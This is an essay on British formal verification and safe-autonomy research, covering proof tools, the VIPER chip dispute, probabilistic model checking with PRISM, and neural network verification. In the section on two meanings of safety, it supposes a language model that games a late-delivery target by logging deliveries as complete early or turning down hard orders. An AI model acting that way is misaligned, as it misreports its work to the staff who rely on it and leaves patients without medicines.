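# Formal verification and safe autonomy research in British computer science departments

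## British verification research and the question it raises

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system, or the system's code, meets a specification, which is an exact statement, usually in logic, of what the system must or must not do. British computer scientists have worked on verification methods since the late 1960s, at first for programs, later for microchips, and from about 2010 also for robots and neural networks. A more practical discipline developed alongside this work, concerned with arguing to regulators that a machine is safe enough to use. Certification is a regulator's or assessor's formal acceptance that a system meets the requirements for its use.

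Over roughly the last two decades, other researchers, some of them a short walk from the verification groups, began working on alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, especially when nobody can write the intention down in full. Both communities describe their subject as safety, yet they had little to do with each other. Judging why requires some understanding of what a proof about a machine covers.

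### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a hospital buys a wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. The system is the physical robot, with its motors, sensors and software, working in a corridor with people in it. Logic can't be applied directly to a physical machine, so an engineer writes a model, a simplified mathematical description that keeps only what seems to matter for the question at hand.

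In a very small model, the corridor has ten cells and time runs in steps. The robot stands in cell r and one person stands in cell p. The robot's sensor detects anyone in the robot's cell or the two cells ahead. If it detects someone, the robot stays still for that step; otherwise it advances to cell r + 1. During the same step, the person may stand still or walk one cell in either direction.

The specification is that the robot must never move into a cell where a person ends up. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time, this is written G (moved → r ≠ p), which means "at every step, if the robot has just moved, it and the person are in different cells".

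A proof is a sequence of valid inference steps, here leading from the model to the specification. The robot moves only when the person is behind it (p ≤ r − 1) or at least three cells ahead (p ≥ r + 3), and the move takes it to r + 1. A person who began behind the robot has reached r at most, and a person who began ahead is still at r + 2 or beyond, so neither can be in the robot's new cell. This argument applies at every step, regardless of what happened earlier, so the specification always holds.

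A computer can reach the same result by trying every permitted move from each pair of positions, of which the model has only 100. This is model checking, in which an algorithm verifies a system by examining every behaviour its model allows. The University of Oxford's *Research Themes* stresses that such a search, unlike testing, amounts to a mathematical proof.

A visitor then runs towards the robot at two cells a step. He starts three cells ahead of it, beyond the range of its sensor, and both enter cell r + 1 on the same step. The theorem is still true, because it covers only people who walk at one cell a step and a sensor that never misses anyone.

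The specification also has gaps. A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies it. The engineer might therefore add a requirement that every delivery eventually arrives, but that requirement is false in this model. A model checker would produce a counterexample in which a person stands two cells ahead of the robot and never leaves. To prove the requirement, the engineer has to assume that the way ahead always clears eventually. Neither requirement rules out a robot that parks across a fire door or brings the wrong patient's tablets.

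Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that designers cannot model features of the environment they do not know about, and must rely on expectations of what could happen. The paper, which gives the view of an international working group with several British members, also discusses the difficulty of verifying specifications. For example, a vehicle might be required to have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers cannot test this directly, because unverified vehicles would have to drive those hours. Instead, they work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be for the whole vehicle to meet the target, and then verify the parts. Leahy and colleagues consider it an open research problem to establish that this derivation is correct and complete. Even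 a simple rule, such as stopping ten feet short of a pedestrian, involves perception, decision and braking, each with its own kind of model, so a proof about one of them does not prove that the vehicle will follow the rule.

### Proof tools at Edinburgh, and the VIPER dispute

The corridor proof fits in a paragraph, but proofs about real programs are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them, so the early British work went into getting machines to check them. Robin Milner wrote a proof-checking program called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) at Stanford in 1972, then moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and began building a better one. *From LCF to HOL* is a firsthand account by Gordon, who joined the Edinburgh project in 1975. The Stanford program stored whole proofs and ran short of memory, so Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the steps, much as a lecturer with a small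 blackboard rubs out the early lines to make room.

With the steps gone, the system needed another way to prevent false theorems. Milner made "theorem" a type of data whose only starting values are axioms and whose only operations are rules of inference. He and his assistants designed a programming language, ML, whose type checker rejects any attempt to make a theorem another way. Users can then write whatever programs they like to search for proofs. If the axioms and rules are sound, a bad program may fail to find a proof, but it cannot prove a false theorem. Gordon recounts that two users of HOL, a descendant of LCF, noticed that its early rules for making definitions could introduce a contradiction. Adding side conditions fixed the problem.

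Milner also developed a theory of processes, the Calculus of Communicating Systems, which can be used to calculate how a system behaves from the behaviour of parts that run at the same time and exchange signals. A robot, a lift and an automatic door would together form such a system. He was founding director of Edinburgh's Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science and received the Turing Award in 1991, as the University of Cambridge's *Robin Milner, FRS FRSE* records.

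Mike Gordon took LCF to Cambridge in 1981 and turned it into HOL, at first for reasoning about hardware. Researchers there soon applied it to a commercial microprocessor, VIPER. Scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of the Ministry of Defence, had deliberately kept VIPER's design simple for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control, and they subcontracted part of its verification to Cambridge. Avra Cohn, a former student of Milner's, did the proofs. Her account of them, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, is still one of the clearest statements of what such work can and cannot establish.

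The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail. Cohn proved that the second level, which breaks each instruction into a sequence of events, agrees with the top level, which gives only the instruction's overall effect. But both levels used the same unexamined expression for the chip's arithmetic unit, so the proof did not check the arithmetic. The third level did include the arithmetic, and Cohn worked out the effect of every instruction there, but for practical reasons she never finished comparing the results with the top level. These results also assume that nobody resets the machine in mid-instruction. She found small errors in the designers' two upper descriptions, but they were apparently absent from the chips, which the manufacturers seem to have built from different documents. When she first translated the third-level diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two lines,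 a mistake she later caught mostly by luck.

She concluded that logic cannot be applied to a physical chip or to a designer's intention. Verification relates one description to another, and nobody can prove that either description is accurate.

Meanwhile the chip was on sale as verified. By July 1990 its first commercial user, an Australian firm developing railway signalling and crossing controls, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded *Computer Weekly*'s story to the mailing list of HOL users. The ministry answered that the matter depended on how one interpreted the words, and that it knew of no VIPER chip that had failed. It may well have been right about the chips, but Cohn had objected to the claim that they were verified. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, thought the dispute reflected a fundamental disagreement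 about what "proof" means. Cohn's modest remedy, which is still good advice, was never to call a device "verified" without naming the levels of description that the proof connects.

### Oxford, York and the move to robots

Tony Hoare came to Oxford in 1977 and built up its Programming Research Group. He had already proposed Hoare logic in 1969. Its basic statement has the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For the hospital robot, {gap ≥ 2} advance {gap ≥ 1} states that a robot with two clear cells in front of it still has one after moving forward, provided that nothing else moves. A few rules let one build a proof about a long program from proofs about its lines. Hoare later developed Communicating Sequential Processes, a theory of interacting programs similar to Milner's, and the University of Oxford's *Sir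 Tony Hoare FRS FREng* credits it with shaping both programming languages and industrial verification tools.

Industry as a whole was slower to adopt formal methods. In 1995 Hoare recalled that ten years earlier many formal methods researchers had predicted that programmers would gratefully accept whatever help the field could offer. He called himself "the most mistaken among them" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Tony Hoare*).

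York approached the problem from the regulator's side. John McDermid became professor of software engineering there in 1987 and, according to the University of York's *Professor John McDermid*, has advised Rolls-Royce, the Ministry of Defence and NASA. The department's work centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The corridor proof could be one piece of evidence in a safety case for the robot. The case would also need brake tests, sensor trials and, above all, grounds for believing that visitors do not run. According to the University of York's *High Integrity Systems Research Group*, York researchers devised the goal structuring notation, a widely used way of setting out such arguments. In its submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, York claimed influence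 on ISO 26262, the international standard for software and electronics in cars. This is the department's own account of its impact, but most formal methods groups could not point to a place in a standard that carmakers follow.

Robots challenge the assumptions behind this earlier work. Leahy and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy. An assembly-line robot works in surroundings so controlled that its makers can predict everything it will do, whereas an autonomous system makes its own decisions in places that nobody fully controls. A hospital corridor is partly controlled, and a public road much less so. The University of Oxford group, which had worked on pacemakers and wireless protocols, moved on to self-driving cars, care robots and the neural networks inside them. Public and charitable funding followed. York ran a £12 million programme on assuring robots from 2018 to 2023, with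 26 demonstration projects (University of York, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*). A £33 million national programme on trustworthy autonomous systems included a verification group, established in November 2020. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's test cases, including a firefighting drone and a robotic arm that helps people to dress.

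By then the departments had recognisable specialities. Birmingham and then Oxford became known for probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a failure is, and for PRISM, a tool that does this. Liverpool became known for proofs about the small program that makes a robot's high-level decisions. That work later moved to Manchester, where the University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification* now lists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Clare Dixon. Imperial was known for verifying systems of several interacting agents and, later, neural networks, and York for safety cases. Edinburgh had the foundations Milner left and a growing interest in robots. Its neighbour Heriot-Watt, judging by the university's *High-integrity software-intensive systems*, combined formal modelling with conventional systems engineering. Bristol specialised in testing robots and vehicles systematically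 in simulation.

### Two meanings of safety

In nearly all of this work, "safety" means freedom from stated hazards in a stated use. Someone lists the hazards (such as a collision, a blocked fire door or the wrong medicine), someone defines the setting, and the engineers show that the hazards are absent or rare enough.

Alignment researchers usually use "safety" to mean that a system pursues what people intend. They are concerned with general-purpose learned systems, such as large language models, which are trained on broad data and used for tasks that nobody fixed in advance. If the hospital gave a language model control of its delivery schedule and told it to reduce late deliveries, the model could start logging each delivery as complete when the robot leaves the pharmacy. No robot would hit anyone and the figures would improve, but the ward would still be waiting for its medicines. If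 the hospital forbade this, the model might instead turn down the orders most likely to run late. Conversely, a system that pursues exactly what the staff want can still run someone over if its brakes are worn, so neither kind of safety guarantees the other.

British verification researchers did notice the gap. Mousavi and colleagues separate a system's reliability from its "beneficiality", which concerns why a system acts as it does and whether it is working for our benefit. They observe that if a robot is bent on harm, we would rather it were unreliable. They took the term from a chapter that Fisher co-wrote with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on alignment. But they treat beneficiality as verifiers usually treat a requirement, by writing it down and then proving that the system meets it. Their real-world example of a breach is a machine that pollutes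 more than the law allows, a case where the law had already supplied the specification.

Before 2023, alignment research in Britain took place mostly outside these groups. It was done mainly at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, at Cambridge research centres concerned with existential risk and the future of intelligence, and at the London company DeepMind. As late as 2024, Leahy and colleagues called AI "somewhat orthogonal" to the verification of autonomous systems. They were defining the scope of a paper and said that verifying AI mattered, but the phrase would be unusual in an alignment paper.

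Why, then, did two fields concerned with safe machines, in one country and sometimes in one university, have so little contact? One answer is that formal verification cannot apply to a general-purpose system, because there is no complete specification for a proof to start from. Others reply that it can apply if developers design AI for proof from the outset, and ARIA, a British government research funder, is backing that view through its Safeguarded AI programme. A more modest view is that the safety case is the part that transfers, whether or not it contains formal proofs. Or the reasons may have little to do with mathematics, since the two fields had different sources of funding and separate career paths, and people on each side held attitudes that gave them little reason to read the other's work.

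## Probabilistic model checking: calculating how likely a system is to fail

The proof about the hospital corridor assumed that visitors never run and that the robot's sensor never misses anyone, but no hospital can guarantee either. Without those assumptions a collision is possible, and an ordinary model checker will report that the robot can fail. The same is true of every machine that moves among people, so to decide whether to use this one, the hospital needs to know how often it will fail.

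Probabilistic model checking uses a model of a system to calculate how likely it is to fail, so that the result can be compared with a safety limit. Much of this work is by Marta Kwiatkowska and David Parker at Oxford and Gethin Norman at Glasgow. Kwiatkowska's *Advances and Challenges of Quantitative Verification and Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* gives a typical safety property, that the chance of an airbag failing to activate on impact is "tolerably low". Some industries already express such limits as numbers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie various technical standards. The calculation shows whether a design, as modelled, stays within the limit, but not where the limit should be set.

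Their tool is PRISM, which began as part of Parker's doctoral thesis. According to his home page, *David Parker*, its first official release came in September 2001, and by January 2021 other research teams had published more than 400 papers that used or built on it. Parker worked on it at Birmingham for many years before he moved to Oxford in 2022. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on a rival tool called Storm, lists eight probabilistic model checkers and counts PRISM's modelling language among the de facto standards for describing a model.

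### Chance and choice

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, which has a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. Suppose the hospital robot is waiting outside a ward door with its medicines and always drives at the door fast. After one step, it has delivered them with probability 0.80, is still outside with probability 0.15 because someone was in the way, and has collided with probability 0.05.

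In a Markov chain these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the robot reached it. This assumption can be false. If somebody has left a trolley in the doorway, a robot that has just failed to get through is more likely to fail again, and the chain is wrong until the engineer adds a separate state for "blocked last time".

A Markov decision process extends a Markov chain by letting an agent choose an action in each state. The outcome of each action is random, with known probabilities. Formally, the process consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose the robot can also approach the door slowly. A slow approach results in delivery with probability 0.60, leaves the robot outside with probability 0.39 and results in a collision with probability 0.01.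 The states "delivered" and "collided" are final.

A strategy is a rule for picking actions, which may take account of everything that has happened so far. Once someone fixes the strategy, only chance remains, so every strategy has a definite probability of success. PRISM's users ask about these probabilities in temporal logic with an added operator, P. Some queries about the robot would be:

- Pmax=? [F≤3 delivered]: what is the highest probability, over all strategies, of delivering within three steps?
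- Pmin=? [F≤3 delivered]: what is the lowest?
- P≥0.95 [F≤3 delivered]: does every strategy deliver within three steps with probability at least 0.95?

F means "eventually", and the ≤3 sets a deadline. U means "until", so ¬hazard U goal describes a robot that stays out of a hazardous place until it reaches its goal. An R operator specifies expected totals, such as the number of steps a journey takes or the battery charge it uses. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker set out the full logic in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2022), with a robot on a six-cell grid as their running example.

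### Value iteration, worked by hand

PRISM has several ways to answer such queries. The usual one is value iteration, which works backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, a robot still outside the door has no chance of delivering on time, so its value is 0. A robot that has delivered has the value 1, and one that has collided has the value 0. Each round then allows one more step. For every state and action, the algorithm averages the previous round's values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and keeps the best action:

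V(k+1, s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(k, s′)

Here V(k, s) is the best achievable chance of delivery from state s with k steps left, and the sum runs over all next states s′. For the robot outside the door, three rounds give:

| Steps left | Fast now | Slow now | Best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.92 | 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.80 = 0.912 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.92 = 0.938 | 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.92 = 0.9588 | 0.9588 |

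With one or two steps left, the robot should go fast. With three, it should start slowly, because a failed slow approach usually leaves it free to try again, and it now has time to. If the hospital requires a 0.95 chance of delivery within three steps, the table shows that the robot can meet the requirement by going slowly on the first step and fast on the next two. Computer scientists call the calculation of such a plan "strategy synthesis". The engineer states the requirement and the tool produces a controller that meets it, rather than checking one that somebody has already written.

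The query P≥0.95 [F≤3 delivered] is false for this robot because it covers every strategy, and the worst one delivers with probability only about 0.925. Some strategy does meet the 0.95 threshold, but that doesn't guarantee that a robot programmed to follow a different one will meet it.

The requirement also didn't cover collisions. The slow-fast-fast strategy leads to collisions in about 3.2% of deliveries, which few hospitals would tolerate. The slow-slow-fast strategy reduces this to about 2.2% and still meets the requirement, with a 0.956 probability of delivery. PRISM can look for such compromises, but only among quantities that someone has specified. It uses multi-objective model checking, which optimises one quantity subject to limits on others or plots the whole trade-off as a curve.

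Now suppose that a new floor polish makes the robot slide. A slow approach now collides with probability 0.04 instead of 0.01 and leaves the robot outside with probability 0.36. Starting slowly therefore succeeds with probability 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.92 = 0.9312. Going fast throughout is better, but it succeeds within three steps with probability only 0.938, so the robot can no longer meet the requirement. The algorithm was correct in both cases, and the guarantee changed because one measured probability rose by three percentage points.

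If the hospital sets no deadline, the best plan with the original figures is to go slowly every time, which succeeds with probability 0.60 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.984. Value iteration approaches that figure without reaching it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping when the values barely change can give a badly wrong answer. For example, a machine that succeeds with probability one in a million at each step, and otherwise tries again, is certain to succeed eventually. But the first round changes its value by only 0.000001, and a program that stopped there would report almost no chance of success. Newer versions of the algorithm close in on the answer from above and below, so the gap between the two bounds limits the error. PRISM added one such method, interval iteration, in 2017.

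### A search drone, and how models grow

*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, by Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of synthesis. It models a small four-rotor drone that searches a grid for objects and carries them to a depot. The model is based on simulations of a real drone in a laboratory at the University of Glasgow. The existing controller sweeps the grid row by row and flies back to recharge when its battery falls below a set level. With two objects on a grid of 7 × 4 cells, there are 378 possible placements, and the model for each has about 200,000 states.

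The researchers then used PRISM to find when the drone should recharge to minimise the expected mission time. The synthesised strategies recharge when the drone is near its base, rather than waiting for the battery to run low. In one layout, the expected mission time fell from 285.8 to 138.0 and the probability of completing the mission rose from 0.949 to 0.975. Across the six reported layouts, the expected time fell by 39% to 60%. These figures were calculated from the model, not measured in flight. They also somewhat overstate the benefit of the new strategies, because each model placed the objects at fixed positions, and a strategy optimised for one layout can exploit those positions.

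To remove the advantage, the team built models in which the drone doesn't know where the objects are. The chance of finding something in an unsearched cell is the number of objects left divided by the number of unsearched cells. PRISM now chose the search path as well as the recharging. For a grid of 4 × 4 cells and one object, the model had 403,298 states and PRISM found the lowest expected mission time in 1.2 seconds. For 6 × 4 cells and two objects, it had 149,723,921 states and PRISM took 514.5 seconds to find a minimum expected mission time of 53.94. The researchers had already simplified this model to save space, for instance by treating the whole flight back to base as a single step.

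Eight extra cells make a large difference because the model has to record which cells the drone has already searched. Each new cell doubles the number of possible records, so eight cells multiply it by 256. A grid of 10 × 10 cells would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, about 10³⁰, even without including the battery. Model checkers of every kind face this problem, known as state-space explosion.

PRISM handles large models mainly by storing them symbolically. It writes each state as a string of zeros and ones and stores the transition probabilities in a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that branches on one digit at a time and ends in a number. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram keeps one copy and points both branches to it. If the robot's motor fails with the same probability in every cell, the diagram can hold that rule once instead of once per cell. Kwiatkowska and colleagues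 recount that researchers used this method to analyse models of the Bluetooth wireless protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states. The saving depends on regularity, and communication protocols are highly regular. A model of a hospital in which every doorway has its own measured probabilities would have far fewer identical branches to merge.

Another option is to simulate the model many times instead of searching it exhaustively, and estimate the probability with a stated statistical error. This works best for models without choices. Even so, Kwiatkowska and colleagues listed efficiency as a major limitation for complex real systems in 2022. Faster computers also won't make it possible to prove a result for systems of every size by checking one size at a time. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting arrangements make a certain self-repairing network slowest to recover, and probabilistic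 model checking supported the conjecture. Mathematicians took more than ten years to prove it for networks of every size.

Some synthesised strategies have run on physical robots. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeatedly solves Markov decision processes as its map changes. They also report a sea trial of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, in which strategies from a planner using probabilistic model checking did better than the existing hand-designed ones. This is good evidence that the strategies are useful, but weaker evidence about rare accidents, because no trial of ordinary length could confirm a failure rate of, say, one in a million.

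### When somebody else is also choosing

A Markov decision process has one decision-maker and treats everything else as chance. Other people and robots, however, choose their actions rather than acting at random. In 2012, PRISM's developers introduced PRISM-games, an extension that handles stochastic games, in which several players choose actions and chance determines the outcome.

In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a human operator who tells a robot to go east or west, and the robot then picks its speed. The query ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [¬crash U target] is true if the operator can get the robot to its target without a crash, with probability at least 0.6, whatever the robot does. The only change needed to value iteration is that it takes the action with the highest value in the operator's states and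 the one with the lowest value in the robot's.

When players move at the same moment, neither can wait to see what the other does. For example, two robots might want to pass through the same cell from opposite directions. In the paper's small model, if both try to enter the cell, they crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay where they are. A hostile opponent could exploit the predictability of a robot that always moves immediately, so the best strategy may be to pick actions at random with calculated probabilities. To find these probabilities, the algorithm has to solve a small optimisation problem for every state in every round.

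Most robots in a hospital do not work against one another, however, so assuming the worst of them wastes time. PRISM-games can instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Since there may be many, it picks one with the highest total result across the players. The resulting guarantee is weaker than a worst-case guarantee in that it depends on the other robots following their equilibrium strategies.

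Games take a lot of computation to solve. Giaquinta and colleagues would have preferred to model their drone as a game between its controller and the uncertain environment, but they found that the tools could not handle models of that size.

### Who supplies the probabilities?

These calculations depend on someone having specified the right states and probabilities in the model, a limitation that practitioners acknowledge. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) call exact transition probabilities "an unrealistic requirement in many real-world settings".

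Suppose the hospital tests the robot at the ward door on 100 slow approaches, preferably with dummies, and counts one collision. A standard 95% confidence interval for the collision probability then runs from below 0.1% to above 5%. That range includes 1%, at which the robot meets its requirement, and 4%, at which it fails, so 100 tests are too few to show whether it meets the requirement. If slow approaches still deliver 60% of the time, the robot meets the requirement up to a collision probability of about 1.96%. Ten collisions in 1,000 tests would give an interval ending at about 1.8%, just below that limit.

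One reply is to put the interval into the model. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability, and PRISM has supported such models since version 4.8, released in 2023. The algorithm then assumes an imaginary opponent, conventionally called nature, who picks the most damaging probabilities that the bounds allow. In the value iteration formula, each action now counts for its worst case:

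V(s) = max over a of [ min over μ in U(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′) ]

U(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that fit the bounds for action a in state s, and μ is one of them. Suppose the probability of a collision when going slowly is anywhere between 0.01 and 0.04, and the chance of delivery is still 0.60. In the worst case, starting slowly gives a 0.9312 probability of delivery within three steps, while going fast throughout gives 0.938. The robust strategy, which has the best worst case, is therefore to go fast throughout, and it guarantees 0.938 across the whole interval. If the floor was never slippery, the hospital has given up a strategy with a 0.9588 probability of delivery. But it has also learned that its data do not support the 0.95 requirement, which a single estimated probability would have hidden.

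The bounds can come from data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The system, or something that behaves like it, runs many times while a program counts how often each action in each state leads to each outcome. The program turns each count into a confidence interval, and these intervals make up the model. If all of them contain the true probabilities, a robust strategy will do at least as well on the real system as calculated.

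It is hard to guarantee that all the intervals hold at once. To be 95% sure of a model with 1,000 unknown probabilities, the standard method divides the 5% allowance for error by 1,000, so each interval has to hold with 99.995% confidence. Such intervals are wide unless there is a lot of data, and wide intervals lead to conservative strategies. Much of the recent Oxford work uses what engineers already know about a system's structure to get more from each test. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, split the state into parts. If a lift, a door and a battery can each be in ten conditions, there are 1,000 combinations to learn about, but only 30 separate conditions if the parts change independently. In their experiments, this cut the data needed for a useful guarantee by orders of magnitude, though the engineer has to be right about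 which parts influence which.

The 2026 paper uses a different kind of knowledge, namely how a system's unknown probabilities are related. Its example is a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the rover's position fixes the known weights v₁ and v₂, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels. Ordinary intervals ignore this connection, so they allow the first channel to be poor at one rock and excellent at the next, although it is the same channel. Schnitzer and colleagues instead turn every measured interval into a constraint on θ₁ and θ₂ and keep only the pairs that satisfy them all. Tests in one place then improve the estimates for places the rover has never visited. Finding the best robust strategy for the resulting set is computationally intractable in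 general, so they solve the problem for slightly larger sets that are easier to handle. The guarantee stays valid but is a little weaker than the data would justify.

He and Parker applied intervals to games in which players move simultaneously, and measured the effect of the extra caution. They took existing PRISM-games examples and allowed the uncertain probabilities to vary, in most cases by 0.01 either way. Where the players were direct opponents, the calculation took at most about twice as long as it did without intervals, even for a model of more than two million states. Where each player had its own goal, the calculation could take far longer. For two robots coordinating their movements in a model of 20,450 states, the time rose from 8.6 seconds to 48 minutes. The sum of the robots' chances of success also fell, from 0.49 to 0.40. Even errors of one percentage point in each probability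 accumulate over a long path through a large model.

These replies deal well with wrong probabilities but help much less when the list of states is wrong. He and Parker require every transition either to have a probability above zero or to be excluded altogether, so their approach allows for an outcome being likelier than expected, but not for one that the modeller left out. Some methods for learning from data are more flexible and allow for transitions that nobody has yet observed, but only between states already in the model. If no state represents a visitor running down the corridor, widening the intervals won't add one. The intervals also don't account for changes in the hospital since the tests, and data collected at night, in empty corridors, give a sound guarantee only for nights.

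### Robots that see through a neural network

Modern robots add a further difficulty because they perceive their surroundings through neural networks, and an engineer cannot write down a network's behaviour as a short table of probabilities. One option is to replace the network with its measured error rates. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and their co-workers have also tried including the network itself in the game.

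*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) defines games between two agents that perceive through neural networks but decide by conventional rules. Suppose a robot's network takes two numbers, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and outputs "near" or "far". The robot can react only to these two outputs, so the network divides the possible inputs into regions within which the robot perceives the same thing. An algorithm that can work out these regions can analyse a manageable number of them instead of infinitely many positions. The model also includes the network's mistakes, so if the network classifies a person one metre away as "far", the calculation takes account of what the robot does next.

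According to the 2022 paper, no general algorithms existed for games in which the players have only partial information, as is usually the case when they rely on sensors. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) addresses this case, and Parker lists three more papers on games with neural perception from 2024. The theory is hard even without a neural network. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that, for a single agent that cannot tell exactly which state it is in, some basic questions are undecidable, such as whether it can eventually reach a goal with a given probability. No algorithm can answer these questions in every case, so PRISM returns upper and lower bounds.

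Putting a network into the game also means modelling every input the network receives. That is reasonable when the inputs are a distance and a direction, but a camera image has millions of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which images a hospital corridor will produce. Finding where the network's output changes from "near" to "far" also requires proving something about the network itself.

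## Proving properties of neural networks

Suppose the hospital robot has a camera, and a neural network labels each picture "person" or "clear". The hospital can measure how often the label is right on a thousand pictures of the corridor. Even with a good score, the network may still mislabel a picture that looks almost the same as one it got right. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer.

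In *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, Kwiatkowska describes two networks that misclassified traffic lights after small changes to the images. One recognised a red light in a photograph taken in Oxford, but labelled it an oven after researchers added 11 white pixels. It made the same mistake when they printed the altered pictures and photographed them from several angles. The other had won a public contest to recognise traffic lights, for which the organisers released over 18,000 dashboard-camera images. Changing one pixel made this network classify a red light as green, in one case with 95% confidence.

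Machine learning researchers had reported adversarial images by 2013, and they looked for them mainly by optimisation or random search, which can miss examples that exist. Verification researchers had spent decades on methods that can prove no counterexample exists, and around 2017 several groups began applying them to neural networks. A trained network suits these methods in one respect, because it is a fixed arithmetic formula that a computer can read in full, however little people understand it.

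### Stating the problem

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a function to the total. In most of this research the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each unit passes a positive total through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. It therefore has two modes, active and inactive, and its graph is a straight line in each.

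Let f be the function that the whole network computes, C a set of inputs and P a property that the output should have. The verification problem is to prove the following statement or find a counterexample to it:

for all x in C, P(f(x))

Local robustness is the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For a picture x₀ and a distance ε, the statement becomes:

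for all x, if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then label(f(x)) = label(f(x₀))

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single input. If black is 0 and white is 1, then ε = 0.1 lets every pixel become up to 0.1 lighter or darker. The choice of distance affects which pictures a proof covers. Adding a white pixel to a dark background changes one input by nearly 1, so a proof for ε = 0.1 would not cover the traffic-light pictures with a few white pixels.

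### A proof by hand

A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to verify on paper. It computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is to calculate interval bounds, which means passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2. The bound of 2 is correct but too high to prove the property. The calculation treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x, so it includes the impossible case where both equal 1.

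Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves this. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit is at most 1 and the second is 0 because −x is never positive, so the total is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the total is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves that y never exceeds 1.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound for a case and discards the case if the bound proves the requirement there. Otherwise it splits the case and calculates a bound for each part. Along the way it also runs the network on sample inputs, since a single violation disproves the requirement. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.9, trying x = 1 would have disproved it immediately.

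A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, because the two x terms cancel. In a large network, straight-line bounds take more computation than intervals, so a verifier's designer has to choose between checking many cases quickly and checking fewer cases more slowly.

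### Why the number of cases explodes

If the network instead has n inputs, each between −1 and 1 and each with its own pair of units, the largest possible value of y, the sum of all the units, is n. To prove that y is at most n + 0.5 using interval bounds, the verifier must split every input, because each split input adds 1 to the bound and each unsplit input adds 2. That makes 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty.

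The same thing can happen in any ReLU network. If the bounds leave n units undecided, meaning that each could be active or inactive, there are 2ⁿ combinations of modes. Straight-line bounds work for the example above, but no known bounding method is both fast and good enough for every network.

There is probably no algorithm that can verify every ReLU network quickly. A verifier looks for a counterexample by searching for an input and output that satisfy given linear inequalities, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a pair is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. The proof uses ReLUs to compute logical operations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false,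 then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 when a, b and c are all 0, and 1 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". With a few similar components, a network can encode any puzzle from a standard family of logic puzzles, and finding an input that produces a certain output solves the puzzle.

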